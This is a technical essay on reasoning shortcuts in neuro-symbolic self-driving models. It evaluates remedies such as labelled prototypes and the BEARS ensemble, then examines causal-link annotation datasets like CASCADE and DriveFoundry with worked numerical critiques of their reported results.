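Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the earlier example with a green light, a red light and a pedestrian, each alone in a scene, 36 maps from true to predicted concepts gave the right actions. If annotators mark whether there is a red light in every training scene, 8 of those maps also match the labels. If they also mark pedestrians, 4 do, and if they mark green lights too, only the intended map does. Labeling only red lights stops the network from mistaking pedestrians for red lights, but the network can still predict a pedestrian at every red light.

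Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network, called a decoder, redraws the image from the predicted concepts, and the loss grows with the difference between the two images. If "red light" comes on for both lights and people, the predicted concepts don't determine which the decoder should draw, so merging the two concepts raises the loss. Swapping them doesn't, because the decoder can learn to draw a person whenever "red light" is on. Street scenes are also a poor fit for this method, since 21 yes-or-no concepts leave out nearly everything the decoder would have to draw.

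The entropy term mentioned earlier, which rewards even use of each concept's values, has the same limitation. It lowers the reward for a network that reports every red light as a pedestrian, because that network never uses "red light", but not for a network that swaps the two. Even use is also a doubtful target on BDD-OIA, where the average reason applies to about 12% of scenes rather than half.

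Researchers can also give each concept its own detector, so that "pedestrian" and "red light" share no internal features. But a pedestrian detector that receives an image of the whole street can still learn to respond to the traffic light.

### Two digits that should have been enough

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared three of these remedies on a task with handwritten digits. The network takes two digits as input and learns only from their sum. The training pairs are 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8 for the even digits, and 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9 for the odd ones. The network can still get all the even sums right if it reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7.

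For partial labels, they labelled every 4 and every 9. In principle, this is enough to determine all ten digits. If the network reads 4 correctly, then 4+6=10 determines the 6 and 4+8=12 determines the 8. Then 0+6=6 determines the 0, and 2+8=10 determines the 2. The 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way.

The table shows the F1 scores for the digits. Semantic Loss penalizes predictions that break the rules, and the other two systems are the rule-based ones from the emergency-vehicle test.

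| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and labels for 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

With labels alone, the networks did not reach the only solution those labels allowed. DeepProbLog scored so low that it had evidently not learned even the two labelled digits. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results, the entropy term and the labels together are enough for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, and reconstruction adds almost nothing. This contradicts their statement that only all three remedies together work for these two systems.

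### Labelled prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy uses a few labelled images as fixed points of comparison. For the concept "person", it works like this:

1. A network $f$ turns each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space.
2. The method averages the embeddings of a few scenes labelled "person". This average is the prototype for "person". A second prototype comes from scenes without the label.
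3. For a new scene, it measures the squared distance to each prototype and converts the distances into probabilities.
4. It does this for other labelled scenes and adds an error to the loss if they land nearer the wrong prototype.
5. For scenes without concept labels, it passes the probabilities to the traffic rules, which compute an action. An error in the action also adds to the loss.
6. Training adjusts $f$ to reduce both errors, and the method recomputes the prototypes from the labelled scenes.

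If $S_k$ is the set of labelled examples of class $k$, the prototype and the probability are

$$\mathbf{c}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x \in S_k} f(x), \qquad p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_j\rVert^2}}.$$

A scene at a squared distance of 1 from the "person" prototype and 3 from the other has a probability of $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-3}) = 0.88$ for "person".

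Suppose the rules require a stop, but the network has found neither a red light nor a person. Detecting either one would correct the action. With prototypes, training should move the scene's embedding towards whichever concept it already resembles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that each prototype's pull on the embedding depends on the probability the network already gives that concept, and they credit the method's success to this. But an ordinary softmax output layer scales its corrections by the same probabilities. The advantage more likely comes from the fact that prototypes remain averages of labelled images, whereas an ordinary layer can change its weights freely to satisfy the rules.

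On the digit task, one labelled image of each digit was enough to reach an F1 score for digits of 0.96 with DeepProbLog, 0.98 with Semantic Loss and 0.95 with Logic Tensor Networks. An ordinary DeepProbLog network that first trained on the same ten images, along with rotated, shifted and otherwise altered copies, reached only 0.55.

The method depends heavily on having a labelled example of every concept. If a concept has none, its prototype starts at a random point near the average of the others. In a second task, with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

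### The test on 126 street scenes

For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used reason labels for 126 images, less than 1% of the training set. In an appendix, they report about 200 examples per concept, which would require repeating images or using more than 126. They trained 21 prototype networks, one for each reason, and used DeepProbLog for the rules. The baselines in the table also have a separate detector for each reason.

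| Model | Reasons, F1 | Concept collapse | Actions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason labels | 0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| Labelled images used before the main training | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.07 |
| Labelled images used during the main training | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
| Prototypes | 0.16 ± 0.15 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |

Prototypes doubled the reason score and more than halved the collapse, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia conclude that the method's ability to mitigate shortcuts is evident here too. The evidence is weaker than that. The prototype model answered only 60% of the yes-or-no questions about reasons correctly. An average scene has about 2.5 of the 21 reasons, so a model with this accuracy must name at least six false reasons per scene on average. A program that named each reason at random in 37% of scenes would also have an accuracy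 of 60%, and its mean F1 would be about 0.15. One that named every reason in every scene would score about 0.20. (These figures are arithmetic from the paper's label counts. They assume that the reason score is a plain average over the 21 reasons and that the test images resemble the training images.)

The lower collapse doesn't change this, because random answers also produce many different combinations of concepts. The experiment shows that prototypes stop the model from giving the same few sets of reasons everywhere, but not that the new reasons are better than guesses.

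The spreads are almost as large as the scores, or larger. They probably reflect differences between common and rare reasons more than differences between training runs, because the prototype model's accuracy on reasons varied by only 0.03.

The action score on BDD-OIA also fell by about a third, from 0.61 to 0.41, and the concepts were still mostly wrong. On the digit task with DeepProbLog, correct concepts had come with correct sums.

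One result does favour prototypes. As Andolfi and Giunchiglia added more training scenes without reason labels, the ordinary version's concepts got much worse, even though it kept learning from the labelled images, while the prototype version's concepts stayed about the same. The extra scenes give an ordinary network more opportunities to satisfy the rules with wrong concepts, so collecting more driving data with only action labels may worsen the problem.

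The gap between 0.96 on digits and 0.16 on streets suggests that success with digits depends on conditions that street scenes lack. Each digit has its own image, and its shape alone determines its name. On BDD-OIA, all 21 networks receive the same 2,048 numbers describing the entire scene, and some reasons, such as a lane line or a distant rider, are a very small part of that scene. The numbers come partly from a layer that Sawada and Nakamura trained for their bottleneck model, which learns from reason labels. If that layer had already learned from the full set of labels, the prototype model had more help than 126 images and still scored poorly.

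### Do scenes with the same label lie close together?

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theoretical argument for using few labels assumes that the embedding separates the concepts. All scenes of one class must lie nearest to the same prototype, even if that prototype has the wrong name. One labelled example is then enough to correct the name for the whole group, and the method rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of the concept would.

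The two pedestrian frames discussed earlier make this assumption doubtful. Both show people crossing, but only the frame without a red light has the label "person". Suppose a simple embedding has two numbers, where the first is 1 if people are on the crossing and the second is 1 if the light is red. The scenes labelled "person" all lie at $(1,0)$. Suppose ten other labelled scenes lack that label: seven with a green light and an empty crossing, two with a red light and an empty crossing, and one with a red light and people crossing. The average of these ten is $(0.1, 0.3)$.

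A new scene with people crossing at a red light lies at $(1,1)$. Its squared distance is 1 to the "person" prototype and $0.9^2 + 0.7^2 = 1.3$ to the other, so the model gives "person" a probability of 0.57, contrary to the annotators' label. If the ten scenes had contained the three kinds in nearly equal numbers, the second prototype would have been near $(0.33, 0.67)$ and the probability about 0.39, so the choice of those ten scenes can reverse the label of the new one.

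The network could satisfy the separability assumption by learning an embedding in which one number is high only when people are crossing and the light is not red. But it would have to learn the effect of the light from as few as six labelled examples of "person", which might also fit "people crossing and no traffic light in view", as in the earlier example with 100 invented stops. Andolfi and Giunchiglia don't connect their paired frames with the assumption, so this objection is an inference from how the labels work.

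Labels that recorded only whether people are present would suit prototypes better, because the people in the two frames look much the same.

### An ensemble that disagrees about concepts

In the August 2026 version of their introduction to reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues list prototypes among the remedies, but still describe effective mitigation without significant annotation work as an open problem. Training on all of BDD-OIA's reason labels improved DeepProbLog's concepts in the 2023 experiment, but it requires the annotation that the other remedies are meant to avoid.

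*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* has a more modest aim. It leaves the shortcuts in place and tries to make the model uncertain about the concepts they affect. The method, BEARS, trains an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions it averages. Each new network has to choose the right actions while predicting different concepts from the networks before it. The $t$-th network maximizes

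$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(c \mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards the right action $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the new network's concept probabilities equal the ensemble's average and grows as they differ more. The third is the network's own uncertainty about the concepts. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ weight the last two terms.

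Suppose the first network reports both red lights and pedestrians as "red light". A second network that did the same would earn nothing from the second term. If it reports both as "pedestrian" instead, it still stops in the right scenes and earns $\ln 2 = 0.69$. At a red light, the ensemble then gives these probabilities:

| | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1 | 0 | 1 |
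| Second network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The ensemble is certain that the car should stop but uncertain about the reason. Neither network can change its output for a green light without getting the action wrong, so the ensemble stays certain about that concept. The method must track which concepts each network predicts together. If it treated the two averages as independent, the probability of stopping would be only $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

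A small digit task shows this effect on real networks. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and the training sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. The other two still come out right if it reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. DeepProbLog read 43% of the digits correctly with or without BEARS, but BEARS reduced its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, from 0.69 to 0.37.

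### Results on BDD-OIA

For BDD-OIA, the researchers trained 20 networks with DeepProbLog and compared BEARS with an ordinary ensemble, whose networks are not trained to disagree about concepts. They also tested a probabilistic bottleneck, a single network that outputs a range for each concept instead of one value. They trained all the models without reason labels. The scores are averages over five runs.

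| Model | Actions, F1 | Reasons, F1 | Calibration error for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| With a probabilistic bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| With BEARS | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

BEARS gave the lowest calibration error but slightly reduced the action score. Its concepts also improved somewhat, but no more than with the probabilistic bottleneck. These reason scores aren't comparable with the prototype results, because the same system without remedies scores 0.34 in this set of results and 0.08 in the prototype results.

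A calibration error of 0.58 is still large, since a model that guessed each reason by tossing a coin and claimed to be certain would have an error of only about 0.5. The figure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers report much smaller errors with BEARS for separate groups of reasons: 0.14 for going and stopping, 0.10 for right turns and 0.02 for left turns. Together these groups contain all 21 reasons, so the same calculation could not give an overall average of 0.58. If the group figures treat each combination of reasons as a single answer, a model could get a low error by being very unsure and usually wrong.

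It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement between the networks. On BDD-OIA, the researchers weighted disagreement at 0.1 and each network's own uncertainty at 1. A single network trained to be unsure might have done nearly as well, but they did not compare against one.

Good calibration is not always useful, either. If "obstacle: person" applies to 7% of scenes, a model that gives it a probability of 0.07 every time is perfectly calibrated, but a driver learns nothing about the scene in front of her. For safety, the model should be less sure in the scenes where its concepts are wrong, which the average error doesn't measure directly.

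### When doubt is enough

A warning can prevent harm even if the model never learns which concept is right. Suppose the ambulance from the emergency test may proceed only when the probability of "pedestrian" is below 0.05. If its network reports every person as a red light, that probability might be 0.01 at a crowded crossing, and the ambulance would drive on. The two-network ensemble gives a probability of 0.5, so the ambulance waits.

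The ambulance also waits at a red light when the crossing is empty, because the ensemble gives the same 0.5 there. This uncertainty makes the ambulance safer but prevents it from using the emergency rule unless it has another source of information, such as a human driver or a separately trained pedestrian detector.

In an ordinary car, a display could show "red light or person" instead of choosing one. A safety driver would then know not to count on the car waiting for people once the light turned green. The car described earlier stops only for lights but reports a person, so this vague reason would be safer than confidently naming the person.

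However, the warning appears only if the networks disagree. If all 20 learn to report people as red lights, perhaps because lights are easier to recognize, the ensemble will be wrong with high confidence. The paper proves that a large enough ensemble can reach the greatest possible uncertainty, but this may require as many networks as there are maps that fit the actions. For BDD-OIA that number has hundreds of digits, so 20 networks can cover only a tiny fraction of the maps. Each added network also increases training time.

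### Choosing which scenes to label

A model's uncertainty can also show where labels would help most. The researchers tested this on a model that had to decide whether several pictures of coloured shapes followed the same pattern, such as "all the same colour". They began with labels for ten red squares, then in each round added labels for the ten objects whose predicted shape and colour were most uncertain.

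With BEARS, the model identified more than 90% of the concepts correctly after 50 requests for labels. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, no better than with objects picked at random, because an overconfident model's uncertainty estimates don't show which concepts need checking.

The researchers did not repeat this experiment on BDD-OIA. On that dataset, an ensemble that confuses people with red lights should select scenes containing either one. A picture of people on a crossing without traffic lights would be especially useful, because "person" is the only correct answer under either way of labelling. If there is also a red light, the annotator again has to decide whether to mark the people as well as the light. Labels that leave out the people would train all the networks to leave them out, and the ensemble's uncertainty would disappear even though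 the people were still on the crossing.

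## Does annotating causal links solve the problem?

In BDD-OIA, a blank "obstacle: person" label may mean that nobody is in view, that the people in view are out of the way, or that they are in the way but the annotator considered a red light reason enough to stop. Several newer datasets replace the flat list of reasons with causal links, each connecting something on the road to something the car does.

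To keep presence apart from causal role, a link needs five parts:

$$(o,\; s,\; a,\; r,\; [t_1, t_2]).$$

Here $o$ is an object, $s$ its state, $a$ an action of the car, $r$ the object's effect on that action, and $[t_1, t_2]$ the period when it has that effect. Anyone can check the object and its state against the video without knowing what the car did, but judging the effect also requires considering the car's action. The period matters because an object can stay in view after it stops affecting the car, or start affecting it only when something else changes.

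The example below adds causal links to Andolfi and Giunchiglia's frame of people crossing at a red light, in which the annotators marked only the light. The times and the person at the bus stop are invented. The frame comes at 5 seconds, the light turns green at 6, and the people clear the crossing at 8.

| Object | State | Action | Effect | Period of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Red for the car | Stop | Forces it | 0–6 s |
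| Group of people | Crossing in the car's path | Stop | Forces it | 1–8 s |
| Person at the bus stop | Standing on the pavement | Stop | None | – |

The flat list for the same frame contains "stop" and "traffic light is red", and it would be the same if the crossing were empty. The links show two causes at 5 seconds but only one at 7 seconds, when the light is green and the car is still waiting.

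The format lets annotators record the second cause but doesn't require them to. An annotator who thinks the light was reason enough can still enter "none" for the people.

### Linking causes to actions in video

Ramanishka and colleagues (2018) labeled the causes of driver actions in the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which Li and colleagues later used to test object removal. When the driver stops or swerves, one layer of labels gives the cause, such as a crossing pedestrian, congestion or a red light. Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASCADE* that such datasets record only direct causes and attach them to whole clips or coarse stretches of video. If a car stops because a van ahead has stopped for a stop sign, the label records the van but not the sign.

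CASCADE is a way of annotating such scenes and a dataset of 2,066 20-second clips annotated entirely by people. Annotators record the car, other road users, traffic lights, objects such as signs and cones, and parts of the road such as crossings. Each recorded road user has an unbroken timeline of actions, and each light has a timeline of colours. Two kinds of causal link connect the timelines.

A "because of" link connects an action to its direct cause, which may be another road user's action, the colour of a light, a sign or a part of the road. Annotators must give at least one link whenever the car stops, slows down or yields, though they may mark the cause as "unknown". One action can cause another, so links can form chains. For example, the car stops because a van stops, and the van stops because of a stop sign. About 28% of the clips contain a chain of two or more links.

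An "influenced by" link is weaker than a "because of" link. It attaches to a road user for a period of time, rather than to an action, and identifies something that shapes the driving without triggering a particular action. For example, a speed-limit sign influences a car that is just keeping to its lane. Most influences are lights, signs and cones, while "because of" links point mainly to other road users' actions and changes in the lights.

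The dataset has 3,749 "because of" links, and in 335 of them the cause is unknown. The cause is unknown in about 3% of the links explaining the car's own actions, but in 27% of those explaining other road users' actions (arithmetic from the paper's counts). The annotators watched from the car's camera, which shows what the car faced much better than what other road users faced. But the camera can also miss the cause of the car's own actions. The car's driver may slow down because of something in her mirror or because a passenger has spoken, and an annotator who sees brake lights ahead will have no reason to enter "unknown".

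At this level of detail, annotators and reviewers spent between half an hour and two hours on each clip, about 1,500 hours in all, and BDD-OIA has eleven times as many clips.

CASCADE also omits road users that neither interact with the car nor influence it. It has 2,118 road-user entries, some of them for groups, or about one per clip. A pedestrian who is missing from the record may still be in the picture, so the links separate presence from causal role only for people whom an annotator already considered relevant. If these records were used to train a pedestrian detector, many people in the images would be unmarked, as with BDD-OIA. The first release also has only part of the information about where everyone is, since most of the labels that distinguish standing on a crossing from standing near it belong to a second stage of annotation.

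Second, the links explain why an action occurred, not why an alternative did not. A "because of" link therefore cannot record BDD-OIA's reasons against an action, such as "solid line on the left", unless the line made the driver do something. For yellow lights, annotators note whether the car could have cleared the junction safely, but otherwise they describe actions that somebody performed.

### Two causes of the same stop

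In CASCADE, annotators can give an action several causes. At the red light, they could link "stop" to both the light's red phase and the people walking. Like other "because of" links, the link to the people would cover the whole stop. But the red phase has its own end, so a program could work out that the people were the only remaining cause after 6 seconds. Annotators could also end the stop at that point and begin a "yield" caused only by the people.

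If an annotator decided that the light alone caused the stop, the people would have no causal link to the car. The weaker "influenced by" link can't connect them, because the rules allow it to lead from the car only to traffic lights and traffic objects. The annotator might then leave the people out of the record.

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude from the length of their chains that scenes with several causes are fairly common. But in a chain, one cause leads to the next, as the stop sign causes the van to stop. The light and the people are separate causes, and either would be enough on its own. Of the 2,979 "influenced by" entries, 333 name more than one influence, but the paper's counts don't show how often annotators gave an action two causes of this kind.

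*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) handles multiple causes by ranking them. Annotators with driving experience choose up to five objects in a frame that matter for the driver's decision and number them by influence. Their instructions give priority to traffic controls and to objects that are near, moving or likely to affect the space the car is about to enter. At the red light, the light would probably come first and the people second. This ranking also follows a convention, but the convention is published and the annotation still includes the people.

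The dataset covers 416,119 frames from Waymo's recordings of unusual driving situations. Of its 395,379 ranked objects, 67.9% have rank 1 and 25.3% have rank 2. If every frame with a ranked object has exactly one at rank 1, then 37% of those frames have at least a second relevant object. Annotators who could name only one reason would often have to leave something out in those frames. The rank doesn't show whether the second object would have been enough to stop the car, as a group of people on the crossing might be, or only called for a little more room, as a parked van might.

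*DriveFoundry* (2026), by Yao, Jiang and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, comes closest to the five-part form. It distinguishes a key object, such as "pedestrian", from a key factor, such as "the pedestrian is entering the ego vehicle's path". The ego vehicle is the car whose decisions are annotated. The annotations link factors to decisions, and each link has a role and its own period of validity. A factor is a "motive" if it supports a decision and a "constraint" if it restricts one, and it can be both. At the junction, the planned route would be a motive for driving on, the red light a constraint until 6 seconds, and the people a constraint until 8 seconds.

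One of the developers' published examples shows this situation. At a junction with a red light and people on the crossing, the explanations from two other driving models cite only the light as the reason for stopping, while the explanation from the model trained in DriveFoundry cites both. The developers chose this example, but they also ran a blind comparison on 298 scenes. Human judges passed an explanation only if the factors, the decisions and the connection between them were all correct and nothing was invented. They passed 84.2% of the explanations from the DriveFoundry model, against 78.5% and 68.1% for the other two.

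The scheme also has a formal test for whether a factor matters. Let $h$ be a scene, $\tilde h$ the same scene with factor $f$ changed, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions that are allowed in a scene. For an action $a$,

$$\Delta_{f \to \tilde f}(a) = \mathbf{1}[a \in \mathcal{A}(h)] - \mathbf{1}[a \in \mathcal{A}(\tilde h)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A result other than zero means that changing the factor changes whether the action is allowed.

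For the action "go" at a red light with an empty crossing, turning the light green gives $0 - 1 = -1$, so the light matters. With people on the crossing, turning the light green gives $0 - 0 = 0$, because the car still may not go. Removing the people while the light stays red also gives 0. As in the tests of faithfulness, only changing both factors together shows an effect, with a result of −1. The formula is a version of the "but for" test and fails in the same case. Yao and colleagues take a nonzero result as evidence that a factor is relevant and don't claim that zero rules it out. They have a second formula, for whether a factor changes how much better one action is than another, but it can't be used for "go" here because it compares only actions that are allowed in both scenes.

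### Causes chosen with hindsight

An annotator who has watched the whole clip knows how it ends. If a car slows down and a child runs into the road a second later, the child looks like the cause, even if a parked van hid her when the driver began to brake.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, try to prevent this mistake in a dataset about roadworks. Language models that can read images write the labels, in four steps:

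1. The model chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list. It sees six frames: two from before the moment in question, one from that moment and three from after it.
2. It chooses the causes from the first three frames only.
3. It combines decision and causes into one sentence, without looking at any image.
4. A judge model scores the result from 0 to 10 against frames from the whole clip. Only labels that score at least 8 go into the training data.

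In the example of the child, step 2 could not name her, because she isn't in any of the three frames. But some knowledge of the outcome still gets in. Step 2 receives the decision from step 1, which used later frames. It also receives a list of objects that a program has sorted by whether they lie within a corridor around the path that the car went on to take. This could even hide the true cause. If the driver steered around a row of cones, her path avoids them, so a cone far enough to the side would be on the list of peripheral objects, although the model may still choose it. (This follows from the design. Jiang and colleagues present the restriction as a safeguard and don't report how many labels it changed.)

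An annotator has to know that the car stopped to explain why it did, so some hindsight is unavoidable. But the annotator doesn't need to know what happened afterward. DriveFoundry follows the same principle by storing later observations separately, as evidence of how a decision turned out.

Step 3 of WorkDrive also calls for the most immediate causes rather than every background condition. This excludes the general state of the roadworks, but it doesn't help when two causes are equally immediate, such as the light and the people.

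### Rewriting BDD-OIA's explanations

*VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a vision-language model to replace the explanations in BDD-OIA, rather than annotating new scenes. It describes many of the original explanations as vague or inaccurate. In its main example, the image is labeled "traffic light is green", but no traffic light is visible. The labels also don't explain why the car should slow down or why it can't turn left.

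The researchers gave GPT-4V the last frame of each clip and asked it to identify the objects, say which mattered most for driving, and describe each one in detail. Most scenes received up to five new descriptions, such as a pedestrian crossing from left to right in front of the car.

The annotators may have been right about the green light, though. They watched five-second clips, and a car passing a traffic light loses sight of it before the clip ends. In that case the label is right, but GPT-4V could not have confirmed it because it was given only the last frame. Another possible explanation is the confusion over the label names. Xu and colleagues list certain scenes under "traffic light is green", and Hosseini Azad and colleagues list the same scenes under "follow traffic". If the later names are correct, some of these scenes will have no traffic light in them. To know which explanation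 is right, someone would have to watch the clip and look up which column the label came from.

The new descriptions are richer than the old labels, but they aren't causal links, because they identify what matters on the road without specifying which action it matters for. A later step links them to an action by giving GPT-4V the descriptions and the correct decision, then asking which descriptions belong to that decision. This is the reasoning from outcome to cause that WorkDrive tries to limit. If the model is given "stop" as the answer, it can pick whichever description sounds like a good reason to stop.

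The paper's main text reports no human check of the new descriptions. Some indirect evidence of their quality comes from versions of the driving model trained on only the image branch or only the text branch. On BDD-OIA, the text version had a lower mean F1 for actions than the image version, 0.711 against 0.726. On PSI, where people wrote the descriptions, the text version did better, 0.447 against 0.424. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* attributes the difference to errors in GPT-4V's descriptions. But the two datasets differ in other ways too, and a description can help predict an action without naming its cause. One of the paper's illustrations includes a description of a car parked at the side of the street, which the paper calls wrong.

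### Would another annotator name the same cause?

One group of workers annotated each CASCADE clip, and a separate group checked the annotations, including the causal links, against a list of questions, corrected small errors and sent bad annotations back. Schmalfuss and colleagues don't report how often two people who annotate the same clip from scratch give the same causes. Review can't replace that figure, because a reviewer who reads that the car stopped because of the red light will see a red light and a stopped car, and may well approve the annotation without thinking of the people.

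The figure matters because CASCADE is meant as an answer key. A program can compare a model's links with the annotators' one by one, so no language model has to judge free text. But suppose the annotator linked the stop only to the light, and the model links it to both the light and the people. One of the model's two links counts as false, so its precision is 0.5, even though many drivers would consider its answer better.

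Suppose that seven in ten annotators would include the people in such scenes. Two randomly chosen annotators would then agree in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases. If nothing else in the scenes predicts the choice, even the best possible model would match a randomly chosen annotator only 70% of the time. Without an agreement rate, readers can't tell whether a score of 70% is poor or the best achievable. The CASCADE paper reports no model scores yet, so it is also unclear how far current models are from the annotators.

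The other projects give partial answers. In AnchorReasoning, a second annotator checks the choice and ranking of objects, and a third settles serious disagreements. Bao and colleagues report high agreement between people and their automatic tools on simple states. For example, a colour rule agreed with people on 97.8% of 11,318 traffic lights. These figures measure agreement about what is on the road, which is easier to establish than whether it caused the driving decision.

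In WorkDrive, one person with experience in autonomous driving scored 100 labels. The judge model, GPT-5.2, agreed with this person in 92% of cases on whether a label was good enough to keep. Much of that agreement may be because most labels were good enough, with an average human score of 8.4 out of 10. GPT-5.2 also wrote the labels in the version of the dataset that gave the best results, so it was judging its own work there. With only one person scoring, we also can't tell whether people would agree with each other.

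Scoring the two halves of an explanation separately would at least show where models go wrong. AnchorReasoning does this in part. GPT-5.5 gives each explanation a mark of 0 or 1 for describing the object and its state correctly, and another for describing the object's effect on the car correctly. The output "a person is crossing, so the car can continue" would get 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The published score is the average of the two marks, so this output gets 0.5, the same as one that mistakes the person for a van but correctly concludes that the car must stop.

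If the average score is $S$, the share of explanations with both marks lies between $2S - 1$ and $S$. The best model in the comparison, Alpamayo 1.5, scored 0.84 for its explanations of single objects after training on the new labels, so between 68% and 84% of those explanations earned both marks. For explanations that weigh all the objects in a scene, it scored 0.80, which puts the share between 60% and 80%. Reporting the two marks separately would remove this uncertainty with no extra work.

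### From the labelled cause to the model's action

WorkDrive and DriveFoundry call their explanations "chain of causation", a name they take from Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that NVIDIA published in 2025. Alpamayo-R1 writes a short causal explanation and then plans a path. Its training labels break each decision into a manoeuvre, the factors that caused it and a text that connects them. According to Schmalfuss and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote about 90% of these labels, and people wrote the rest, which NVIDIA has not released. Schmalfuss and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Mayumu, Deng and Mukala for the claim that such model-written reasoning often contradicts the scene.

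NVIDIA's researchers report that agreement between Alpamayo-R1's reasoning and its actions rose by 37% after reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good outputs. Whether this is evidence that the reasons guide the actions depends on what the researchers counted as agreement.

WorkDrive has a simple version of such a reward. Its model writes a reason, then declares one of five manoeuvres, such as "steer left", and then draws a path. The reward is 1 if the path bends the way the model declared, 0.5 if the direction is right but the bend is too sharp or too slight, and 0 otherwise. The declaration matched the path in 80.2% of cases before this training and in 100% afterwards. The share of paths that hit an obstacle also fell, from 11.5% to 7.0%.

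This reward doesn't depend on the stated reason. "Steer left because of the cones" and "steer left because of the parked van" receive the same reward if the path goes left, even if there is no van. The 100% result shows that the model takes the action it states, but not that the cones influenced that action.

Some of these models can act without first identifying a cause. The DriveFoundry model has a part that identifies causal factors, but its fastest route proposes and rates paths without running that part. Training on causal labels has shaped the layers that all the parts share, much as the reason labels did in Xu and colleagues' side-by-side network, but the fast decision doesn't depend on any named cause. On the slower route, the planner receives internal numbers from the causal part rather than the factors a person would read. Those numbers may carry information beyond the named factors,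 which is the problem of leakage again. When Bao and colleagues train models on AnchorReasoning, they include some examples in which only the path counts, not the explanation, to keep a direct connection from perception to action.

Yao and colleagues also test their model with questions about how changes to the scene would affect the car, such as whether it could stop yielding once a pedestrian had cleared its path. The model's answer is no, because another pedestrian is waiting behind the first. This is the right way to reason about two causes when either is enough to make the car yield. A language model scored the answers to a whole set of such questions at 61.1 out of 100. But the answers are text, and a model can correctly write that it would wait for the second pedestrian while its planner does not respond to her, so only an edited scene can show what the planner would do.

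Schmalfuss and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their dataset. Experts inferred its links from video, and nobody intervened in the scenes to test them. The timing of events in a clip can sometimes support a link. If the light turns green and the car still waits until the pedestrians have crossed, the pedestrians very probably kept it there. But if the light turns green just as the last pedestrian reaches the kerb, the video can't show whether the driver was waiting for the light or the pedestrians.

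Even a correct causal link describes only the driver's reasons. A model trained on her recordings may stop because of the brake lights ahead while giving her reasons as its explanation. Causal links with times make this easier to detect. Researchers can use them to find the seconds when the light is already green and people are still crossing, remove the people from those frames, and check whether the model's car still waits.
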